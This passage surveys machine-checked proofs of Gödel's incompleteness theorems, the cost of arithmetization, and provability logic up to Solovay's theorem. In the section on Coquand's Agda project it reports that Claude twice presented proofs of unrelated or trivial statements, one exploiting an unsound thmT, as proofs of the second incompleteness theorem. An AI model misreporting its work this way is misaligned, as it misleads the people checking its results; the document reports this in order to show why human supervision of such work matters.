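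Palalansoukî has said that translations between the two systems should be possible, and in 2024 hoped to move some of the by-products into Mathlib. Until translations exist, users of Mathlib's formulas cannot apply the incompleteness theorems to them directly. The project does rely on Mathlib for algebra and for the definition of a computable set. It uses that definition to show that no algorithm decides which sentences follow from a Σ1-sound extension of R0. Since PA⁻ has finitely many axioms, it also follows that no algorithm decides which sentences of this language are provable from logic alone.

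### How far the claim to priority holds

Saitou and Noguchi write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had reported a full mechanization of the incompleteness theorems "entirely within arithmetic". Earlier work on the second theorem supports this claim. Paulson's 2013 proof and Popescu and Traytel's extension of it are about HF, and Bailitis did not prove D3.

Palalansoukî also called the Lean result stronger than Paulson's, because IΣ1 is weaker than PA and HF is equivalent to PA. The Lean theorem does cover more theories in this sense, and it allows infinitely many added axioms, while the Isabelle versions allow finitely many. But it does not imply Paulson's theorem, which is about theories in a different language, and the project has no interpretations to connect the two.

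O'Connor had a complete proof of the first theorem for arithmetic in 2005. His theorem covers consistent extensions of NN, which has no induction, while the Lean version that assumes only consistency starts from IΣ1. Palalansoukî's narrower claim to the first mechanized proof for R0 is more plausible. Harrison's theorem already covered Σ1-complete theories in general, but the example he checked was Q.

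"Within arithmetic" describes the object theory, not the method. The Lean proof shows that a derivation of D3 in IΣ1 exists, but it argues through models and does not construct one. Saitou and Noguchi acknowledge that a direct construction would still be worthwhile, since it would be constructive and could work in much weaker theories, such as Buss's S¹₂. Even the usual route to D3 is uncertain in S¹₂, because it is an open problem whether S¹₂ proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. A proof of the second theorem for S¹₂ has to use a sharper result about a smaller class of formulas.

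## A proof of the second theorem written by a language model in Agda

Saitou and Noguchi's proofs of the incompleteness theorems contain no AI-generated code. Thierry Coquand, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, instead had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, write a proof of the second theorem in Agda. The proof has about 50,000 lines, none written by Coquand. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes this proof and two earlier results that resembled Gödel's theorem but had little to do with it.

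Coquand could find only one published machine-checked proof of the second theorem, Paulson's. Saitou and Noguchi published their account of the Lean proof three months later.

### Consistency without quantifiers

The object theory is Alonzo Church's basic recursive arithmetic, or BRA. It has no quantifiers. Its formulas are equations, combined using "not" and "if… then", and its function symbols stand for primitive recursive functions of one or two arguments. There are fourteen axiom schemes and three rules:

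- Modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B.
- Instantiation: from a theorem, infer the result of replacing a variable with any term.
- Induction on the natural numbers.

A function thmT lists the theorems of BRA, so that thmT(0), thmT(1), thmT(2) and so on are their codes. If thmT(x) = ⌜A⌝, then x serves as the code of a proof of A. "A has a proof" would require the quantifier "there is an x", which BRA lacks. But consistency is a claim about every x, and a formula with a free variable can express it:

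Con: thmT(x) ≠ ⌜0 = 1⌝

If BRA proves this formula, it also proves every particular case by instantiation, so it has in effect proved that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

The Agda theorem has the type

`godelII : Deriv ConSchema -> Deriv P_false`

where `Deriv A` is the type of derivations of A in BRA, `ConSchema` is the formula Con, and `P_false` is 0 = 1. In Agda, a proof of an implication is a function. Here the function turns any derivation of Con into a derivation of 0 = 1, so if BRA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

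The arrow is part of Agda, not BRA. The BRA formula Con → 0 = 1, with x free, would mean that every number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If BRA is consistent, it cannot prove this, because some number codes a proof of 0 = 0, and BRA can verify that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

### Two theorems that were not Gödel's

Claude first worked on its own for several days from a 1961 paper by H. E. Rose. Coquand did not know that Theorem 15 in that paper is false and that Rose had later corrected it. Claude failed to prove Theorem 15 but reported that it had found another route to the second theorem. Coquand was impressed until he saw that the statement Claude had proved had very little to do with Gödel's result. He does not record what that statement was. Agda worked correctly, since it accepted no proof of the false theorem. The error was in presenting a different statement as the second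 theorem.

Coquand then switched to James Guard's 1963 lecture notes, which follow Church's lectures. He wanted to test the model on a text that is precise but has gaps and misprints, and one of the gaps caused the second failure. Guard's specification of thmT requires it to be complete, meaning that for every derivation of A there is a p such that BRA proves thmT(p) = ⌜A⌝. The notes do not formally state the converse, soundness, which is that every value of thmT is the code of a theorem.

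The proof of the first theorem did not reveal the omission. Let G be a formula equivalent to thmT(x) ≠ ⌜G⌝. The usual argument that a derivation of G leads to a contradiction needs only completeness, which serves as D1 here.

Claude went on to claim a very simple proof of the second theorem for a thmT that did not have to be sound. Coquand calls the proof trivial without giving its steps, but an extreme case shows how such a proof can work. Let thmT be the identity function, so that thmT(x) = x. This function is complete, because ⌜A⌝ is itself a number p with thmT(p) = ⌜A⌝. Now suppose BRA derives Con:

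1. thmT(x) ≠ ⌜0 = 1⌝ (the supposition)
2. thmT(⌜0 = 1⌝) ≠ ⌜0 = 1⌝ (instantiation)
3. thmT(⌜0 = 1⌝) = ⌜0 = 1⌝ (definition of thmT)
4. 0 = 1 (lines 2 and 3)

This proves a theorem with the same type as `godelII`, and Agda would be right to accept it. But for this thmT, Con means that no number is the code of 0 = 1. That is false, and BRA refutes it in one line. Of course a consistent theory does not prove a formula that it refutes. Gödel's theorem is surprising because, when thmT is correct, Con is true and the theory still cannot prove it.

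A predicate that the theory proves of every code satisfies D1, D2 and D3, so checking these derivability conditions would not have revealed this mistake. Kreisel's condition, that T proves φ whenever it proves □φ, excludes such a predicate if T is consistent. The predicates of Feferman, Rosser and Mostowski discussed earlier have the opposite problem, since they are true of exactly the provable sentences but the second theorem fails for them.

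In the final version, thmT checks its input and returns ⌜0 = 0⌝ for any number that does not code a correct derivation, so every value is the code of a theorem. The type of `godelII` does not show this, so a reader has to examine the definition of thmT. The paper's technical part, which Claude drafted, uses the word "soundness" for the property that Coquand calls completeness, which shows that the two are easy to confuse.

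### The argument inside BRA

The real proof carries out the argument about G inside BRA. It constructs a function g for which BRA proves

thmT(x) = ⌜G⌝ → thmT(g(x)) = ⌜0 = 1⌝.

The function g turns a coded proof of G into a coded proof of a contradiction. So if BRA proves Con, it also proves G, and the first theorem turns the derivation of G into a derivation of 0 = 1.

To build g(x), write x̄ for the numeral of x and E for the equation thmT(x̄) = ⌜G⌝. Three coded proofs are needed:

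- A proof of E, which records the computation showing that x codes a proof of G.
- A proof of ¬E. Since x codes a proof of G, replacing the free variable in G with x̄ gives this.
- A proof of E → (¬E → 0 = 1), which is a matter of propositional logic.

Two uses of modus ponens combine them into a proof of 0 = 1.

The proof of E is the difficult one. It relies on a lemma that BRA can prove the result of any of its own computations. For every function symbol f, there is a function that takes x to a coded proof that f(x̄) equals the numeral of f(x), and BRA proves that this function does so. The lemma takes the place of provable Σ1-completeness. Its proof doesn't need the separate cases for connectives and quantifiers that Paulson's proof needed, because computable conditions in BRA can be written as equations. The induction only has to follow the construction of f from simpler functions.

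### The code of a numeral whose value is unknown

As in Paulson's proof of D3, the codes have to vary with the value of a variable, here the x in g(x). BRA therefore needs a function num that computes the code of x's numeral:

- num(0) = 0, because 0 is the code of the term 0 in this system.
- num(x + 1) = ⟨2, ⟨c, num(x)⟩⟩, where c is the code of the symbol S and 2 marks the application of a function to one argument.

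The variable x₀ has the code ⟨1, 0⟩ whatever its value, while num(x₀) is 0 when x₀ is 0 and ⟨2, ⟨c, 0⟩⟩ when x₀ is 1. Guard uses an underlined x for both num(x) and the code of x, and he never discusses the difference in his notes. Paulson had trouble with similar notation in HF, where he had to use a relation in place of a function like num.

The proof also requires the fact that substitution leaves numerals unchanged, which holds because a numeral such as S(S(0)) contains no variables. For any particular numeral, BRA can check this by calculation. The general law is that substituting any term for any variable in the term coded by num(x) gives num(x) again. Calculation cannot establish this for a variable x, because the substitution function first checks the mark at the front of a code to determine the kind of term, and num(x) has no definite mark until x has a value.

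BRA can prove the law by induction on x. For 0, substitution returns 0. For x + 1, the code begins with 2, so the function substitutes into the parts. Only num(x) could change, and by the induction hypothesis it does not. Guard does not mention this argument, and Coquand had to tell Claude to carry out the induction inside BRA.

The law matters because BRA's instantiation rule replaces one variable at a time. When a proof replaces two variables one after the other, the second replacement also acts on the term inserted by the first, which may contain num(x). Claude had written special functions to replace two or three variables at once. The law made these unnecessary, which removed about 10,000 lines.

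The removed functions could still be relevant to Guard's open conjecture that BRA cannot prove the consistency of a fragment of itself that has no variables and uses only modus ponens. This is because proving the functions correct does not require induction inside BRA, and the answer to the conjecture might depend on exactly where the reasoning about coded proofs needs induction.

### Recursion on earlier values

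To check a proof, thmT has to check the smaller proofs inside it, which takes course-of-values recursion, as in O'Connor's proof. The standard method builds a table of all the values so far and adds one entry at each step. In BRA, the state after n steps is ⟨n, p, table⟩, where p is a fixed parameter, and a function f maps each state to the next.

Church's only device for recursion is an operation R, which defines a function r from three others:

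- r(x, 0) = a(x)
- r(x, n + 1) = b(c(x, n), r(x, n))

To repeat f, one would like the second line to be r(x, n + 1) = f(r(x, n)). This requires a two-place function b that ignores its first argument and applies f to its second, and no such function is among the basic ones. R itself can produce it in two stages:

1. Define h by h(n, 0) = f(n + 1) and h(n, m + 1) = h(n, m). By induction, h(n, m) = f(n + 1) for every m.
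2. Define b by b(y, 0) = f(0) and b(y, n + 1) = h(n, b(y, n)). By the first stage, b(y, n + 1) = f(n + 1), so b(y, n) = f(n) for every n.

BRA has to prove these equations by induction, because they do not follow from the definitions by calculation alone. It also has to prove that running the recursion for longer than necessary does not change values already in the table. Coquand notes that this material is standard but was not easy for Claude, and that suggestions from ChatGPT helped.

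### Reasoning under a hypothesis

The argument for g uses the hypothesis thmT(x) = ⌜G⌝, but BRA is a Hilbert calculus, with axioms and a few rules but no way to make an assumption. The usual remedy is the deduction theorem, by which A → B can be derived without assumptions whenever B can be derived from A. But this is a theorem about derivations, and Claude had to produce the derivations themselves.

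Coquand knew of a method by Mario Carneiro that avoids the deduction theorem. To work under a hypothesis P, one proves P → A wherever one would normally prove A. Two of BRA's axioms make this possible:

- A → (P → A) puts P in front of any fact already proved.
- (P → (A → B)) → ((P → A) → (P → B)) gives P → B from P → (A → B) and P → A, which is modus ponens with P in front of every formula.

P → P introduces the hypothesis itself. For example, if P is thmT(x) = ⌜G⌝, one can derive from P → P that P implies f(thmT(x)) = f(⌜G⌝) for any f. Claude wrote a small set of lemmas of this kind and used them throughout. Coquand says that Claude picked up the method at once and that the method was crucial to making the project feasible. According to the technical part of the paper, an alternative would have been to prove a deduction theorem for BRA once.

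Guard's notes also use two versions of G that refer to its code through different function symbols. BRA proves that the two terms are equal, but the formulas are different, like J and J′ in Jeroslow's argument. Confusing the two versions is harmless here, because a derivation of one yields a derivation of the other. Claude handled the difference by repeating the proof of the first theorem for the second version.

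### What Coquand contributed

Coquand chose Guard's notes, noticed both times that the theorem was wrong, supplied Carneiro's method and identified the induction about numerals. Claude wrote all the Agda code, including the definitions, and filled in many steps that the notes omit. It is harder to tell how much of this Claude worked out unaided. Claude also drafted sections 5 to 11 of the paper, which contain most of the detail about the gaps in Guard's notes. Coquand reviewed these sections but wrote none of them, so part of the evidence about Claude's work is Claude's own description of it.

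### Chaitin's theorem and the surprise examination

Later in June, *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) reported two more proofs that Claude had written in the same framework. The first proves Gregory Chaitin's version of the first theorem. Let K(r) be the length of the shortest program that outputs r. Chaitin's theorem is that, for some fixed number L, a consistent theory does not prove K(r) > L for any r, although the inequality is true for all but finitely many r.

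The argument uses a program that goes through all proofs until it finds one of a statement K(r) > L, and then outputs r. The program contains only L and some fixed instructions. Writing L takes about log L digits, so for large L the program is shorter than L. If the theory proves K(r) > L for some r, the program outputs such an r, so K(r) is at most the program's length, which is less than L. The search may take a very long time, but running time does not count towards length. In BRA, the theorem takes the form of a function that turns any coded proof of K(r) > L into a coded proof of 0 = 1.

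BRA has to run programs for this, but it cannot define a function that evaluates all of its own functions, because such an evaluator would not be primitive recursive. Without any suggestion from Coquand, Claude wrote a parser and a machine, definable in BRA, that executes a program one step at a time. Claude then had to show that for every function f, the machine reaches the value f(x) after enough steps. The number of steps had to be a BRA function of x, and Claude got stuck trying to find one. Coquand suggested a method due to William Howard and Robin Gandy, which defines an upper bound on the number of steps by following the construction of f. Claude finished the proof with only this hint.

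The other proof proves a version of the second theorem that Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz published in 2010. They based it on the surprise examination paradox. In the paradox, a teacher announces an exam next week on a day the students will not be able to predict. The students rule out the last day, since by then they would know, then the day before it, and so on until no day is left.

In Coquand's version, a program is short if its number is below N = 3^(L+1), and K(r) > L means that no short program outputs r. Let S(r) be the statement that the numbers from r to N do not all have short programs. Assume that BRA proves Con.

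1. BRA proves S(0), because there are N + 1 numbers from 0 to N and only N short programs.
2. Suppose BRA has proved S(r), and suppose that the numbers from r + 1 to N all have short programs. Running these programs confirms their outputs, and BRA can turn this computation into a coded proof.
3. Combined with the proof of S(r), this gives a coded proof that r has no short program, which is K(r) > L.
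4. Chaitin's function turns it into a coded proof of 0 = 1, which Con excludes. BRA therefore proves S(r + 1).
5. After finitely many steps, no numbers are left. S(N + 1) would say that the members of an empty list do not all have short programs, which is false, so BRA proves 0 = 1.

Coquand compares this with the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand at a time never seems to destroy the heap. The argument replaces Gödel's sentence with Chaitin's program, but it still needs arithmetization. Steps 2 and 3 use num, the lemma about BRA's own computations, and coded modus ponens, all from the first project.

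Coquand concluded that models like Claude are excellent for working out the details of a paper but need constant supervision. As of October 2026, his two papers appear to contain the only published incompleteness proofs written by a language model.

### Language models in the Lean project

Saitou and Noguchi finished their proof of Solovay's theorem in April 2025, also without AI-generated code. They then had Claude help with some results in modal and provability logic. The largest was a classification of the laws of provability that one theory of arithmetic can prove about another.

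For this work, one of the two researchers decided on the strategy for the main theorems, wrote the formal statements and had Claude fill in the proofs, often with directions such as which induction to use. Many of these proofs need a separate case for every kind of formula or every rule of a calculus. A textbook would prove a few cases and omit the rest, but Lean requires all of them, and Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in a person writing them out. The classification theorem and a reorganization of the provability logic code took about three weeks.

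In a separate experiment, Saitou and Noguchi had a model write the definitions and statements too. The goal was to prove that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. These sequences can grow enormously but always reach 0. The Lean code has no missing proofs and no added axioms, but Saitou and Noguchi do not count it among their results because a person has not finished checking its definitions and statements.

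### How much a person has to read

Finding proofs may already require less of the supervision Coquand described. In August 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics.

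The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check, however, because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader who understands that one line can ignore the definitions used in the proof, because an error in them could not change the theorem's meaning. The second incompleteness theorem also has a one-line statement in Agda, but that line contains thmT, which depends on the coding of formulas, the substitution function and the checker for each axiom and rule. An error in any of these could change the theorem's meaning without causing an error in its proof. The university lecture *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* notes that a proof assistant cannot guarantee that a statement means what the mathematician intended.

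Proof assistants can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a checker without bugs would still have accepted both of Claude's wrong versions of the second theorem.

A proof assistant can help with definitions if someone thinks of the right property to prove about them. If Coquand had required a proof that every value of thmT is the code of a theorem, the identity function would have failed at once. Someone still has to notice that this property is missing, as Coquand did here.

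## How much of the work is arithmetization

Saitou and Noguchi write that arithmetization is often the main obstacle in proofs of the incompleteness theorems, especially the second. Textbooks give little idea of how much work it involves. In the monograph that Paulson followed, Świerczkowski gives 34 technical definitions for coding syntax and proofs, and justifies them with seven lines of proof. Paulson had to prove the definitions correct before he reached the start of those seven lines. The finished machine proofs contain all this work, so they give a rough measure of it.

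In the table, T is the theory that the theorem is about.

| Proof | Proof assistant | Object theory | Theorem | Conditions | Codes | Bound variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar, 1986 | Boyer–Moore | Z2 (finite sets) | first | T is consistent and adds finitely many axioms to Z2 | sets standing for Lisp lists | names, with a test for capture | 20,000 |
| O'Connor, 2004 | Coq | NN, PA | first | T is consistent, contains NN and can express its own axioms | numbers, by Cantor's pairing | names, with renaming | 44,900, without the standard library and a library on primes |
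| Harrison, 2004 | HOL Light | arithmetic, including Q | first | T is axiomatizable, Σ1-complete and Σ1-sound | numbers | names | 4,400 |
| Paulson, 2013 | Isabelle | HF | both | T adds finitely many true axioms to HF | nested pairs of sets | names in formulas, de Bruijn indices in codes | 12,400, without 2,700 for set theory in Isabelle |
| Popescu and Traytel, 2019–2021 | Isabelle | any that meets their conditions; HF | both | for the second theorem in HF, T is consistent and adds finitely many axioms | left open; Paulson's for HF | left open; Paulson's for HF | 28,000, with a reworked copy of Paulson's proof |
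| Kirst and Peters, 2023 | Coq | Q | first | T is consistent, axiomatizable and contains Q; Coq has a form of Church's thesis as an axiom | polynomial equations | none in the abstract proof | 2,700, without existing libraries |
| Saitou and Noguchi, 2024 | Lean | R0, IΣ1 | both | T is Δ1-definable; first theorem: Σ1-sound, contains R0; second: consistent, contains IΣ1 | numbers read as sets | de Bruijn indices | – |
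| Coquand, 2026 | Agda | BRA | both | BRA is consistent | pairs of numbers | none, since BRA has no quantifiers | 50,000, with no library |

The sizes of Shankar's and Harrison's proofs come from Paulson. The Lean project has no figure because its repositories mix the two theorems with many other results in logic.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

Paulson calls comparisons between these totals "almost meaningless". One reason is that the line count for a single proof can vary. His own proof had 17,000 lines before he removed unused material. He reported just under 14,000 in an earlier draft of his paper and just under 12,400 in the final version. For O'Connor's proof, Paulson gives 47,000 lines, while O'Connor counted 7,036 lines of definitions and statements and 37,906 lines of proof.

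A line also means different things in different systems. The Boyer–Moore prover finds proofs itself, so Shankar's 20,000 lines omit much of the reasoning that a Coq user would have to supply. Coquand's project uses no tactics (commands that construct parts of a proof automatically) and no library, whereas Kirst and Peters built on Coq libraries that already contained the DPRM theorem. O'Connor's lines average only 28 characters, and his files compress to less than an eighth of their size, which suggests a lot of repetition. He considered the compressed size an estimate of how much information the proof contains.

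The theorems differ as well. O'Connor's proof is almost six times as long as the 7,700 lines that Paulson needed for the first theorem, but this does not show that arithmetic is six times as hard as set theory, because O'Connor also developed logic for an arbitrary language, worked constructively, and proved that NN represents every primitive recursive function. The share of a single development devoted to arithmetization is better evidence, because the proof assistant and the author's style stay the same.

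### Where the lines go

Paulson gives the sizes of several parts of his development, and subtracting these from his totals gives approximate sizes for the rest:

| Part of Paulson's development | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General logic: formulas, the calculus and its derived rules | 1,600 | 13% |
| Coding and representability, including D1 | 5,400 | 44% |
| D2 and D3 | 4,600 | 37% |
| The diagonal lemma and the final arguments | 700 | 6% |

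Arithmetization therefore accounts for about 81% of the lines, though this figure depends on what one includes. The coding part contains 1,300 lines that develop subsets, ordinals and functions inside HF, which one could count as general set theory. Excluding these from arithmetization, and adding the 2,700 lines of set theory in Isabelle to the total, reduces the share to 58%. The top-level proofs of the two theorems take fewer than 30 lines each.

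The time Paulson spent supports the same conclusion. The set theory in Isabelle took two weeks, and the work up to the proof that HF proves □φ exactly when it proves φ took five months. The first theorem then took another two months, mostly for proofs inside HF that certain formulas define functions, and the second theorem took four more. These last six months were about half of the project and were spent largely on arithmetization. The first five months also included much of the coding.

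In Coquand's project, the file with the final theorem has 241 lines, about 0.5% of the total, including a repeated proof of the first theorem. The lemma that substitution leaves numerals unchanged made about 10,000 lines unnecessary, all of them dealing with substitution into codes. Coquand does not give sizes for the other files, so the exact share of arithmetization is unknown, but BRA is simple enough to need little general logic.

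The claim fails for Popescu and Traytel's development, where arithmetization is less than half of the total even if all the work on HF counts towards it. The work on HF takes 47% of the lines, the general theory of syntax 33%, the abstract incompleteness theorems 14%, and the basic facts about Q 6%. Arithmetization's share is below half because Popescu and Traytel wanted their theorems to apply to many logics, so they had to develop substitution for all of them.

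General logic was also a major part of O'Connor's work, although he does not give its share. He wanted Coq's types to guarantee that every function symbol in any language has the right number of arguments. Coq rejected his first definition of terms, and the induction principle it generated for his second was too weak to use. He then defined terms and lists of terms together, so he had to prove many facts about lists again for the new list type. His 1,900-line induction about substitution is longer than Paulson's entire file on the HF calculus. Shankar faced a similar burden with the tautology theorem.

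### Why reasoning about codes takes so long

Part of the work comes from having to prove things in a bare calculus, without the proof assistant's automation. For example, Paulson defined falsehood in HF as 0 ∈ 0, and found it surprisingly tricky to show that everything follows from this formula. The axiom that the empty set has no members uses "for all", which his calculus defines as "not exists not". Deriving the usual properties of "for all" seemed to require already having a falsehood to work with.

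Equality causes similar trouble. One of Paulson's axioms is

x₁ = x₂ ∧ x₃ = x₄ → (x₁ ∈ x₃ → x₂ ∈ x₄),

where the variables are four particular ones. To apply it to other terms, the user must first rename these variables and then insert the terms one at a time. In Coquand's project, Claude had to prove by induction on formulas that if BRA proves a = b, then it proves Φ(a) → Φ(b). An Agda user can make such a replacement in an ordinary proof with a single command, and Guard's notes make it without comment.

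Special tools could shorten such proofs, but Paulson found it hard to justify developing a tool he would use only a few times. He copied and edited earlier proofs instead.

Substitution adds to the cost because it has to work on formulas and on codes, and the user must prove that the two operations agree. Paulson's development has four versions:

- for formulas with named variables
- for formulas with de Bruijn indices
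- for codes, in Isabelle's own logic
- for codes, as a formula of HF

Substituting into ¬A gives the negation of the result of substituting into A. For ordinary formulas, this is one line of a definition, but proving the corresponding law for codes inside HF takes about 100 lines.

Substitution takes work even without quantifiers. In Agda, Claude had to prove explicitly that the code of 0 = 1 contains no variables, and to give similar proofs for other terms that substitution leaves unchanged.

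The third cause is that many facts have to be proved as general laws, not just for particular numbers or sets. HF proves every true Σ sentence. Paulson used this theorem eight times and says it saved him gigantic derivations, but it does not cover general laws. For 12 formulas that describe operations, such as substitution, he had to prove inside HF that no input has two different outputs. He proved five of these by induction, and the other seven followed from them.

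The second theorem combines all three difficulties, because the object theory itself has to prove D2 and D3.

### What the shortcuts save and what they cost

Paulson judged that developing number theory inside the object theory would have taken far more effort than dealing with sets that have several names. The disadvantage of using sets is that his theorem is about HF, not PA.

Shankar also saved work by proving that Z2 could represent a Lisp interpreter. Paulson calls that proof a huge effort, but it let Shankar write the coding functions in Lisp without proving separately that Z2 represents each one.

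Harrison's proof is so short partly because it uses truth. However, his theorem does not cover consistent theories that prove false Σ1 sentences, and his method does not provide D2 or D3.

Kirst and Peters needed only 2,700 new lines because they assumed Church's thesis as an axiom. Their theorem depends on that axiom, and their method does not extend to the derivability conditions D2 and D3.

Saitou and Noguchi use models to prove D2 and D3 for arithmetic without writing derivations in IΣ1. They still had to choose a coding and prove general laws about it, and they say models make this work easier but do not eliminate it. The drawback is that their proofs do not produce an explicit derivation.

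An abstract framework like Popescu and Traytel's avoids repeating the final arguments for each theory. Those arguments make up only 6% of Paulson's development, so the framework saves little work for someone interested in one theory.

Coquand's proof omits quantifiers, so it has no bound variables and no quantifier cases in D3. But this omission makes recursion harder to set up and limits the theorem to BRA.

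Most of this work has to be done only once for each theory, which is why Bailitis could add Löb's theorem to Paulson's development with little extra effort. In Lean, Saitou and Noguchi found it easy to add a theorem due to Harvey Friedman, Warren Goldfarb and Leo Harrington. It applies to any Δ1-definable theory T that contains IΣ1. For every Σ1 sentence σ, there is a sentence π such that IΣ1 together with Con(T) proves σ ↔ □π, where □ means provability in T.

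## Provability logic and agents that cooperate by proof

Once a theory satisfies D1, D2 and D3, many questions about what it can prove about its own provability can be answered without referring to codes, using a modal logic called Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL). GL also determines how certain agents treat each other when each can read the other's definition and acts on what it can prove about the other.

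### The axioms of GL

The formulas of GL contain variables p, q and so on, the falsehood ⊥, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are all tautologies and, for all formulas A and B:

- K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- 4: □A → □□A
- Löb: □(□A → A) → □A

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which gives □A from A.

A translation of a formula into arithmetic replaces each variable with a chosen sentence and reads □ as the provability predicate of a theory T. K becomes D2, axiom 4 becomes D3, and necessitation becomes D1. The third axiom becomes the version of Löb's theorem that Bailitis proved inside T. T therefore proves every translation of every theorem of GL.

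Axiom 4 follows from the other axioms, but Saitou and Noguchi found the derivation a tedious puzzle, so they included it as an axiom in Lean. D3 is still necessary in arithmetic even though axiom 4 is derivable, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses D3.

### Finite models

A finite model of GL consists of finitely many worlds, some of which "see" others. No world sees itself, and if x sees y and y sees z, then x sees z. Each variable is true or false at each world, and □A is true at x if A is true at every world that x sees. If x sees no world, □A is true at x for every A, including ⊥.

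For example, let worlds 2 and 3 be the only worlds accessible from world 1, with only p true at 2 and only q true at 3. Then □(p ∨ q) is true at world 1, but □p and □q are both false there, so □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) is false at world 1.

Löb's axiom holds at every world. Suppose □A is false at x. Among the worlds that x sees where A is false, choose a y that sees no other such world. Then □A is true at y while A is false, so □A → A is false at y, and □(□A → A) is false at x.

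Krister Segerberg showed that GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every world of every finite model. A search that alternates between looking for a proof and looking for a finite countermodel therefore always ends, so GL, unlike PA, is decidable.

### Completeness and cut elimination

*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2021) mechanizes Segerberg's result in HOL Light. The main difficulty is that GL is not compact. An example is the set of formulas ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂) and so on, where ◇A means ¬□¬A. Any finite number of them are true together at a world of some finite model, but all of them together require an endless chain of worlds. The usual method of building one large model that serves for every formula therefore fails, and the proof has to build a finite model for each unprovable formula.

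Maggesi and Perini Brogi added an automatic prover in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022). The prover takes a formula and either produces a HOL Light theorem stating that GL proves it, or extracts a model in which it is false. A pen-and-paper proof shows that this search always ends. Saitou and Noguchi proved termination for a similar calculus inside Lean, but their version cannot serve as a tactic.

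Other work concerns sequents. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ expresses that if every formula in Γ holds, so does some formula in Δ. The rule for □ in GL is:

from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

Another rule, cut, lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in its conclusion. Without cut, a proof contains only parts of the formulas it proves, so a computer has far fewer possibilities to search. The usual way to eliminate cuts replaces each one with cuts on smaller formulas. Maniwa and Kashima (2025) explain in *Syntactic Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic GL via Nested Sequents* that this method can fail in GL because replacing a cut on □A can leave another cut on □A. The □A on the left of the rule's premise causes this problem.

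Logicians long disputed whether one cut-elimination procedure for GL terminates. Rajeev Goré, Revantha Ramanayake and Ian Shillito mechanized a cut-elimination proof in Coq, based on an argument by Jude Brighton. Saitou and Noguchi used a shorter argument in Lean. If a sequent has a proof with cut, it is true in every finite model, so by completeness of the cut-free calculus it also has a proof without cut. This shows that a cut-free proof exists but doesn't give a procedure for transforming the original proof into it.

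While using Coq to check a published proof of uniform interpolation, another property of GL, Hugo Férée and colleagues found an error and repaired it.

### Solovay's theorem

Soundness leaves open whether arithmetic obeys further laws of provability that GL misses. Robert Solovay showed that it does not. Let T be a Σ1-sound, Δ1-definable theory that contains IΣ1. Then

GL ⊢ A if and only if T proves every translation of A.

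Saitou and Noguchi completed a Lean proof on 6 April 2025. They know of no earlier mechanization of any result about the arithmetical side of provability logic.

They proved Albert Visser's more general theorem, which also covers theories that are not Σ1-sound. The height of T is the least n for which T proves □…□⊥ with n boxes. The provability logic of T is GL with that formula as an extra axiom if such an n exists, and GL otherwise. For example, PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA) has height 1 if PA is consistent, so its logic is GL plus □⊥.

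IΣ1 and PA are both Σ1-sound, so they have the same provability logic although PA is stronger. Saitou and Noguchi mention that the orderings of sentences in PA and the set theory ZF are no longer isomorphic once □ is added, a result that nobody has mechanized.

Solovay also found the logic of formulas whose translations are all true, whether or not T proves them. If T is sound, □A → A is always true, though T often cannot prove it. Adding this axiom to GL, without allowing necessitation on the result, gives a logic called S. Lean has checked that S proves exactly the formulas whose translations are all true. It has also checked that S proves A if and only if GL proves that A follows from the formulas □B → B for each subformula □B of A.

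### From a finite model to arithmetic sentences

For the harder half of Solovay's first theorem, suppose that GL does not prove A. Completeness gives a finite model in which A is false at a world 1 from which all the others are accessible. Saitou and Noguchi therefore needed completeness for models with such a root, which goes slightly beyond the HOL Light theorem.

Number the worlds 1 to n and add a world 0 that sees them all. A function h starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If m codes a proof in T that h does not end at world j, and h is at a world that sees j, then h moves to j. Otherwise it stays where it is. Let Sⱼ be the sentence "h ends at world j". T proves three facts about these sentences:

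1. Exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ holds, because h can never return to a world and there are only finitely many.
2. If i sees j, then Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ. If T proved ¬Sⱼ, it would have proofs with arbitrarily large codes, and one of them would make h leave i.
3. If i is not 0, then Sᵢ implies □("h ends at a world that i sees"). Since h reached i, T proves ¬Sᵢ. "h reaches i" is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves that too, and hence proves that h moves on from i.

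We translate each variable p as "h ends at a world where p is true". Induction on formulas, using facts 2 and 3 for the □ case, shows that for every world i from 1 to n, T proves that Sᵢ implies the translation of every formula true at i and the negation of the translation of every formula false at i. Since A is false at world 1, T proves that S₁ implies the negation of A's translation. If T also proved A's translation, it would prove ¬S₁.

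But h never leaves 0, because if it ended at some other world i, T would prove the false Σ1 sentence that h moves on from i. Since S₀ is true and 0 sees 1, T does not prove ¬S₁, by fact 2. So T does not prove the translation of A.

In the smallest case, Solovay's construction proves the second incompleteness theorem. GL does not prove □p → p, which fails in a model with a single world, where p is false. For this model, S₁ is equivalent to □¬S₁, because h moves to world 1 exactly when T proves that h does not end there. So ¬S₁ is Gödel's sentence. The translation of p is a falsehood, so □p → p becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T).

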